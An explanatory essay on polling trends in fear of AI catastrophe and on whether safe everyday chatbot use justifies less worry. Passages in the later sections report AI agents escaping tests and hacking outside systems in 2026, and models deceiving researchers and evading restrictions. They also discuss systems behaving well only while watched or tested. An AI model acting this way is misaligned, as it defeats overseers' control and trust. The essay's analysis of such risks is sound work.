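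YouGov hardly changed the wording of its extinction question, but it changed the questions around it. In spring 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions about AI, following questions on job losses, deepfakes and deadly force. In April 2023 YouGov asked it in two polls. It came after only two other questions in one, and in a list of threats to humanity in the other. If the late-2024 poll was more like the 2026 one, people had already thought about many everyday harms, and extinction may have seemed remote by comparison. But Gallup's figure fell too, so the order of YouGov's questions can't be the only reason for the decline.

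Another possibility is that 2023 was an unusually anxious year. YouGov's series begins within days of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Pew's series begins earlier, and concern in it rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots arrived. That is by far the largest change between consecutive surveys in the table. The later dip in the other two series might just show the alarm of 2023 wearing off as the warnings dropped out of the news.

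But Pew's figure stayed at 50% or more while the other two fell. That may be because Pew asks which of two feelings is stronger. Someone whose concern drops from 8 out of 10 to 5, and whose excitement drops from 6 to 3, is still more concerned than excited. Habituation should weaken both feelings, so Pew's figure could have stayed this high whether many people habituated or nobody did.

Differences by age are evidence against chatbot use as the main cause of the decline. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but in Gallup's survey the share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025. The overall decline therefore came entirely from people aged 30 and over. If adults under 30 make up about a fifth of all adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 42% to 30%.

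In Pew's survey, concern fell over those two years only among people aged 50 to 64 (from 59% to 52%) and those 65 and over (from 61% to 56%). By 2026, only 23% of the oldest group used chatbots. Even if using one had made each of those users ten points less likely to be concerned, concern in the whole group would have fallen by only 2.3 points (0.23 × 10). Some of the five-point fall may be chance, but most of any real fall must have come from something other than the group's own chatbot use.

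Older people were more concerned to begin with, and the processes described earlier should work best on people who start with definite fears. Chatbots may therefore have calmed some older people, but the age figures make it unlikely that routine use produced most of the dip.

### The rise

In YouGov's polls, the share of people concerned about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June. Each result has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points (√(4² + 4²)), and the six-point rise is only just outside it. The rise is more believable because YouGov found others over the same three months. For example, the share of people with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50%. YouGov's figure for extinction was still high in spring 2026, and by then Gallup's had risen eight points in a year.

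Worry about jobs doesn't explain the first part of the rise in concern about extinction. Between August 2024 and June 2025, as that concern grew, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%. Worry about jobs may have contributed later, since the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their industry had risen to 41% by spring 2026. Gallup also found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

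Some evidence supports the rival prediction, that capable AI makes the danger more vivid. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. But most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person, not better. These three-year changes are small and don't obviously explain an eight-point rise in negative views in a single year.

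Familiarity was increasing too. In Gallup's survey, 70% of Americans said they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. YouGov found that 37% used AI tools at least once a week in spring 2026, up from 32% in June 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a positive effect on society rose from 26% to 31%, and the share concerned about extinction rose from 43% to 45%. Each of these changes could be due to chance, but they are consistent with more people finding AI useful without finding it less dangerous.

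Rising concern during rapid adoption also resembles what Lima and colleagues found across 25 countries in 2000, when people felt more threatened by technologies that had recently spread fast. If AI follows this pattern, fear of it might fall once adoption slows, but American polls can't yet show whether it does.

#### Young people and liberals

Pew's national figure for concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Familiarity alone doesn't explain these changes, since it would predict something closer to the reverse.

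Concern also now differs more by political views. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and conservatives about a third, and everyone else's concern stayed the same, those changes would raise the national figure by about four points (0.25 × 19 − 0.33 × 1), to around 50%.

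AI use probably doesn't explain this divergence between liberals and conservatives, since the two sides seem to use AI about equally often. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 16% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans had used or interacted with AI almost every day in the past month, while 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not done so at all. Party and ideology overlap heavily, though not completely. Liberals may have come to associate AI with companies or politicians they distrust, or paid more attention to the warnings.

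### The disclosures of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems during tests. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. The incidents were good examples of signal events. They did little harm compared with a catastrophe, but people could easily conclude from them that developers understand and control their systems less well than they had assumed. The incidents also resembled the early stages of the scenario described in warnings about AI catastrophe.

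In June, before these disclosures, the two commentators who discussed The Argument's poll predicted that opinion would move quickly if a crisis made the danger real. Testing that prediction requires answers to the same question from before and after the summer. Gallup ran its survey in May and Pew in June, so the disclosures can't have caused the increases those surveys found. The 45% in YouGov's extinction series is from the spring, also before the disclosures.

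Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans in August and again in September what impact AI was having on society. The share answering "negative" rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since they first asked in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the rise could easily be chance. Half of the September respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer, which suggests many people were undecided.

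Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives in March and 53% in September, so the disclosures made no visible difference to that measure. They could still have been a signal event, because people could reasonably conclude that companies are losing control of advanced AI without expecting any more trouble from the chatbot on their phone. In that case, fear of catastrophe would carry over only weakly to views of chatbots, and the reverse may also be true.

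Even a clear rise in September would be hard to interpret, because people might have been reacting to the incidents, to other news of warnings about AI, or to both. Reuters reports that a researcher left Anthropic that month over fears of an existential threat, and that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of such a threat within ten years at more than 10%. In the same poll, 69% of people said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development.

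If familiarity makes people react less to signal events, as the earlier comparison of train crashes and reactor accidents suggests, the disclosures should have alarmed chatbot users less than non-users. No published poll seems to have compared how much fear changed in each group. That comparison would test the effect of familiarity more fairly than the national trend does, because both groups saw the same news.

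### From 45% to 73%?

In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Most of the gap between this figure and the 45% that YouGov found in the spring might come from differences in how the two pollsters asked, rather than from a rise in fear.

It is easier to agree that a future system "could potentially threaten" human survival than that AI "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% of people chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out these respondents raises YouGov's figure to 54% (45/83) and Quinnipiac's to 74% (73/98), which reduces the gap from 28 points to 20. Quinnipiac calls randomly chosen phone numbers, while YouGov's respondents fill in a questionnaire online, where they may find it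 easier to admit that they don't know.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five high-quality surveys and finds that many people who would otherwise choose a side choose a middle option when one is offered. The table gives figures for four of the surveys.

| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Middle option | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
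| Gallup, May: more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July: impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March: harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | None offered | 34% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, yet the share of positive answers was 9% in one poll and 34% in the other. Opinion could not plausibly have changed enough between March and May to explain the gap. More people were negative than positive in every survey, so question wording affects the measured strength of American opinion more than its direction.

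Roser also notes that Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, and gave recognising speech as an example. Some people may have found that description less worrying than the term "artificial intelligence" alone. Part of the rise since 2021 may therefore come from the wording, and the changes since 2023 are safer to interpret.

His comparison leaves out all polls of volunteers who sign up online, including YouGov's, which is the only series in the first table about catastrophe. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. Careless or joking answers could similarly inflate the number of people who claim to fear extinction. If the share of such answers stayed constant, they would distort the level of YouGov's series more than the trend.

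Other polls from September 2026 found strong support for caution but can't show whether that support had grown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held this view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) again found a political divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

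### Other countries

People in Switzerland also became warier of AI as it spread. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of the Swiss population before and after ChatGPT's launch, with about 1,500 people each time. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The questions were about whether AI should make or assist with decisions that affect people. That is closer to the question of control than most polls come, but none were about catastrophe.

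*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, compared survey results from 17 countries in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with results from the same countries in a survey that began in late 2024. On the whole, people trusted AI less and worried about it more as adoption increased. The second survey began around the time YouGov recorded its lowest figure for concern about extinction in the United States.

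These findings needn't conflict with the American dip, because the surveys started at different times. Both international comparisons begin before ChatGPT, and so does Pew's series, which also shows a large rise between 2022 and 2024. YouGov and Gallup first asked their questions in 2023, when many people had just heard the warnings. A rise to a peak in 2023 followed by a partial fall would produce all of these results. Someone could therefore use the data from 2023 to early 2025 to argue that chatbots calmed the public, or start in 2022 to argue the opposite.

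In Britain, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. Of these, 41% were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. While 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 43% expected to use AI in the future. In September, after a week of warnings about the technology, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern there too.

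A month later, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the public used AI every week, although many people had concerns, especially about privacy and trust. Many Britons evidently use AI despite their worries, and concern remains common even with so much regular use. Some weekly users may also have little choice about using it, which would make their use less likely to calm them.

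### What trends can't show about individuals

Using a chatbot might make people calmer even if fear rose in every country where chatbot use rose. In the example given with premise 4, growing chatbot use lowered public fear by 1.6 points. If alarming news made everyone eight points more likely to fear an AI catastrophe over the same period, public fear would still rise by 6.4 points.

A fall in fear doesn't show that chatbot use reduced it, either. Concern about extinction dropped by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024, while use grew, but it might have dropped by 12 without chatbots. Estimating the effect of use would require a comparison with a place that didn't have them, and no country provides one, because the news and the products reached nearly everywhere at about the same time.

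Comparing users with non-users at one moment can be equally misleading about trends. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This is a rare direct comparison of users and non-users on extinction, and it goes against premise 3. If using AI had caused that 26-point gap, national concern should have risen as AI spread over the following 18 months, but it fell.

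The gap probably had more to do with who the early users were. Young people have been more likely to use AI, and in the same poll 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Frequent users weren't more worried about every threat, since 70% of them were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, compared with 69% of people who never used AI. Some may have tried the new tools because they had been following the debate about AI's dangers.

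People also move in and out of the groups that pollsters compare. The Annenberg survey asked what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years and grouped respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| Use in the past month | Share of adults, Feb–March 2026 | Expected a negative impact | Share of adults, June–July 2026 | Expected a negative impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
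| Many times or almost every day | 38% | 34% | 34% | 29% |
| From once to a few times | 45% | 47% | 45% | 40% |
| Never | 16% | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| All adults | 100% | 42% | 100% | 39% |

AI users were calmer as a group in the second survey than in the first, four months earlier, while non-users were more worried, which is consistent with premise 3. But the groups didn't contain the same people both times. If the newcomers to the "never" group were mostly people who disliked AI and had stopped using it, their move would have lowered the level of worry among users and raised it among non-users, even if nobody had changed their mind. The groups are also small enough that chance could explain much of the change, particularly among non-users, who numbered only 195 in the first survey and 253 in the second.

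Following the same people over time avoids the problem of groups whose membership changes. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. That figure covers everyone, including people who used AI throughout and people who never did. The centre could use its existing data to compare people who started using AI between the two surveys with those who still hadn't used it, although the first group may include only a few dozen people.

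## Is safe everyday use a reason to worry less?

Polls and experiments can show whether people who use chatbots grow calmer about AI, but not whether they are right to. Someone who no longer fears a catastrophe after two years of helpful conversations may have learned something true about AI or just stopped thinking about it. The more those conversations can reveal about the danger, the more likely the first explanation is.

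### A thousand harmless chats

Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with how likely it would be if the belief were false. If it would be equally likely either way, the belief should not change. A doctor who suspects a broken wrist learns nothing about the wrist from the patient's normal temperature, because a normal temperature is just as likely with a broken wrist as without one.

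Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. They can picture 1,000 possible worlds, of which 100 are heading for catastrophe and 900 are safe. They then have 1,000 harmless chats, which we assume for simplicity would have been harmless in every safe world. If the chats would also have been harmless in 99 of the 100 doomed worlds, 999 worlds fit their experience and 99 of those are doomed, so their belief should fall only to about 9.9% (99/999). If the chats would have been harmless in just 50 of the doomed worlds, it should fall to about 5.3% (50/950). To get down to 1%, they would have to think the chats would have been harmless in only about nine of the 100 doomed worlds.

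The same question arises for people who start with a different estimate. A belief of 50% would fall to 49.7% in the first case and 33% in the second. So two people can agree about how well chatbots behave, and even about the initial odds, and still disagree about how likely everyday behaviour would be to reveal the danger.

After the first hundred harmless chats, the thousandth adds almost no evidence of safety, because the chats aren't independent. A model that is harmless today because its developers trained it to be polite, or because it is too weak to do much damage, will be harmless tomorrow for the same reason. If the chats were independent, and each were 99.9% as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one, then 1,000 of them would be only 37% as likely (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a 10% belief in doom would drop to 3.9%.

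Most of this evidence is also public, so it can't justify a large difference in fear between users and non-users. A user's own experience may even be a worse guide than the public evidence, since most people never encounter the rare failures.

### Small tests before large ones

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, is the fullest argument that ordinary behaviour reveals a good deal. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control.

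In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their essay that nobody would give a system that much power until it had proved reliable in less important work. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

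If this is how organisations adopt AI, dangerous systems should tend to fail visibly early on. Suppose a dangerous system had to pass ten tests before gaining real power, with a 20% chance of visibly failing each. It would pass all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so passing them all would lower a 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 1.2%. But helping with recipes and emails is at most the first of the ten tests, and passing one would lower the estimate only to 8.2%. Even on this view, the reassuring evidence comes mainly from hospitals, banks and roads, where mistakes can do serious harm.

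Self-driving taxis are one example of safe everyday use. Waymo began its driverless service in limited parts of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was sunny. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. This record is strong evidence about the safety of the next mile because that mile will be much like the previous ones.

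Narayanan and Kapoor also use the term "speculative" risk for catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further observation could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and more measurements resolved the question. The chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because measurements today can't reveal how future leaders will behave.

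*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six theses. One is that society can put speculative risks in a separate category and give them low priority. The asteroid example rather supports the critics, because a 2% chance of impact was an excellent reason to keep tracking it with telescopes.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the calculation's starting figure of 10%. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 10% as a measurement. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between doomed and safe worlds, which a person has to make, at least roughly, before deciding that years of harmless chatbots are reassuring.

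*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) does not tell people to relax. It explains that "normal" was never meant to trivialise the task of adapting to AI. Because many of AI's effects are impossible to foresee, it recommends building institutions that can cope with shocks rather than relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

### Learning by releasing

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a related argument for gradual release. The company used to expect a sudden jump from AI that solved toy problems to AI that could change the world. On that view, today's systems offer little practice for handling the dangerous one, and OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time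 to adapt and report problems.

A chatbot's harmless behaviour today is a decent guide to how a slightly better version would behave, but it may be almost useless for predicting a later model that differs in kind. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company says this reinforced its belief in gradual release. The episode also shows that a model can pass its tests and then misbehave. The developers who noticed were watching for trouble, and someone using ChatGPT to plan a holiday would not have known about it.

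The case for gradual release is that developers learn from it, but some of what they learn may be alarming. Gradual release is reassuring only if they would stop when the findings were bad. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, doubted that the company would. He argued that its post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under that standard, a company could keep releasing models despite a good deal of weak evidence of danger.

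### Harmless for lack of ability

Chatbots could be harmless in everyday use because they have no tendency to do serious damage, or because they aren't able to. Only the first reason could still apply to a much more capable system. Ordinary conversations don't show which reason is correct, because they look the same either way.

The best recent evidence suggests that the second reason is a large part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as they stood in July, was low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because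 of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it is not an independent measurement of the risk.

If METR is right, a thousand harmless chats with a July 2026 model were almost as likely in a world headed for AI catastrophe as in a safe one, so the calculated risk of catastrophe is much closer to 9.9% than to 5.3%.

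Safety that depends on limited ability also lasts only while ability stays limited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimate the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, so a person who has used chatbots for a year formed most of their impression from much weaker systems than today's.

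Skorburg expects the gap between AI agents' capability and their reliability to offer similar protection for now, but not forever. Today's agents can do remarkable things, but not dependably, and a takeover would require them to do many difficult things in a row without a mistake. On this view, the errors people run into in everyday use are some evidence against an AI takeover this year, though the protection weakens a little with every improvement.

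Anthropic makes a professional version of the argument from experience. It says in a report that, given experience with its earlier models, severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also lists limitations of this argument, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

The second limitation applies to any use of good behaviour as evidence of safety. A system with its own aims, if it were clever enough to understand its situation, would have a reason to behave well until it could safely stop. Developers' measurements may have a similar weakness. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

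Even without deliberate deception, an AI's helpfulness in everyday use may not predict how it will behave later. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope. Soares began with human evolution. In the usual form of this analogy, natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sex and sweet food because, in their surroundings, those tastes led to more surviving children. People later invented contraceptives and artificial sweeteners, which let them satisfy those tastes without the same results. An AI might likewise acquire aims that make it helpful in a chat window but lead to different behaviour once it has more options. Critics can reply that AI development, unlike natural selection, has engineers checking and correcting the results along the way.

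Narayanan and Kapoor make roughly that reply about deception, which they regard as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI makes deception possible but also helps developers detect it. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. However capable it becomes, people can limit which files, accounts and machines it can access, monitor what it does and make its actions reversible.

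*AI as Normal Technology* describes a case where success in one setting was a poor guide to the next. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its makers tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the facts it had used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Yet people discovered the failure and could correct it, as the normal-technology view predicts. People who worry about catastrophe answer that a sufficiently capable system might not leave time for the correction. *AI is not normal technology* adds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they won't necessarily continue that way.

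### Alarms that come too early

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Experts mocked him. One economist compared him to a dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside, according to Fortune (2022).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares named a more general pattern after Lemoine. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the online supplement to their book, holds that all alarms about AI are "first raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person". Others correctly dismiss the alarm as overblown, given the technology of the day. When the technology improves, the issue is hard to raise again because society has learned not to take it seriously.

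Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people were right to dismiss the first claim of this kind, since their best guess is that LaMDA wasn't conscious. The mistake comes later, when people assume that a judgment about one system also applies to its successors. Everyday use gives people many chances to make this mistake. A user who laughed at a chatbot for threatening someone in 2023 judged that chatbot correctly, but may also laugh at a later system that could carry out its threat.

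They also describe a gradual version, in which nobody crosses a bright red line because a "dull reddish-brown" one comes first. Early models have already deceived researchers and tried to get around their restrictions. These attempts were clumsy and endangered nobody, but each made the next less surprising. This resembles warning fatigue but involves more than tiredness, because people have a good reason to dismiss the first warning and keep using that reason after it no longer holds.

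"All alarms" is surely too strong, and Lemoine is only one case. False alarms are also a legitimate reason to trust the people who raise them a bit less, and a theory that explains away every dismissal could keep a mistaken alarm from ever being rejected. Events in 2026 suggest that society can take up an old worry again, though it took real break-ins by AI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that warnings about existential risk have increasingly reached the wider public since agents broke out of tests at AI companies. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

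### When an accepted danger starts to feel real

Using a capable chatbot made Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on AI risk for years, more worried, contrary to this hypothesis. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls first hearing about the danger at a picnic in 2013 and joking about the film *I, Robot*. He came to accept the argument, but it felt abstract. He could picture the burnt cities of a nuclear war, but for AI he could only try to picture tiny robots, which he wasn't good at. Then he tried one of the latest models. He had expected such systems to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised. Over the following months, he grew more worried at a gut level.

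Carlsmith suspects that this was a mistake because, if he already expected models this good, meeting one gave him little new information and he should have been that worried beforehand. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of system by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such systems arrived (5/65). When he imagined facing machines that could outthink people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

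His worked example uses GPT-6, which was then an imaginary future model. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and that you would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate of the chance of doom today should be 42% (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). You can predict that you will probably become more worried, by eight points, but there is a 20% chance that you will become less worried, by 32 points, so the expected change is zero (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32). It would be inconsistent to expect to become more worried on average without being more worried now.

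The same reasoning applies to people who grow calmer. Anyone who believed in 2022 that chatbots would be polite and useful for years before a dangerous system appeared has since seen roughly what they expected, so they have no reason to be much less worried now. Someone who expected chatbots to turn on their users within months was wrong and ought to be calmer.

Carlsmith noticed that familiarity can also dull a fear. When people finally see a machine do what they once dreaded, their everyday surroundings are unchanged, so it's hard to believe that this is the frightening future they imagined. He wants to count his later reactions as some evidence in either direction, including if he one day meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected.

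He also explains how a sensible person could become more worried for a while about something that will probably turn out fine. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile downstream will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If you pass the first mile and see no sign, you know there is a waterfall, and your chance of dying rises to 10%. You can't judge the height of the drop from calm water. Similarly, someone who thinks that very capable AI is likely, and dangerous only in a small share of cases, should expect to grow slightly more worried as it approaches, even if today's chatbots are pleasant to use.

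Carlsmith criticizes fellow worriers who treat every bad sign as confirmation but refuse to be reassured by good ones. If catching a chatbot plotting would raise your estimate of the risk, then seeing one that had ample opportunity to plot and didn't must lower it, even if only slightly.

### What should change a reasonable person's mind

Some observations would be far more informative than another thousand chats. The ratios below are invented, and each row starts from the same 10% belief in catastrophe. A ratio of 2 means the observation is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

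| Observation | Ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Another thousand harmless chats with a current model | 0.99 | 9.9% |
| Much more capable agents work for years with real access to money and computers, and do no serious harm | 0.3 | 3.2% |
| Researchers learn to read models' internal workings well enough to predict their behaviour, and find no hidden aims | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Organisations hand AI important decisions before it has proved itself in smaller ones | 1.5 | 14% |
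| Failures become more serious as models become more capable, despite better safeguards | 2 | 18% |
| Capable models behave well when they detect a test and badly when they don't | 3 | 25% |

Someone who firmly believes in deceptive AI would put the second ratio much closer to 1, since a deceptive system might behave well for years. They would have more trouble dismissing the third, because looking inside a model doesn't depend on how it behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor should be most troubled by the fourth. Their argument assumes that small tests come before large ones, and widespread haste would remove the small tests that are supposed to catch dangerous systems.

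They also made the testable predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The critique *AI is not normal technology* says these predictions are failing or soon will. Superhuman persuasion would matter more for catastrophe than superhuman forecasting, because most of the controls they rely on ultimately depend on a person.

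The break-outs of 2026 are harder to count as evidence for either side, because both can explain them. They happened in tests, and people found them, as the normal-technology view would lead us to expect. But according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and the company didn't disclose it until the end of July. People who chatted happily with ChatGPT in June were having the kind of harmless experience that is supposed to be reassuring, while the break-outs were still undisclosed.

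The reason outside evaluators give for judging the risk low therefore deserves more attention than the judgement itself. If METR reviews a much stronger model and calls it safe because its training and safeguards are good, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would have good reason to lower that estimate. If METR's reason is still that the model can't do enough damage, they should keep their estimate about the same. If METR can no longer give that reason or offer another, they should raise it, even if their own chatbot is more helpful than ever.
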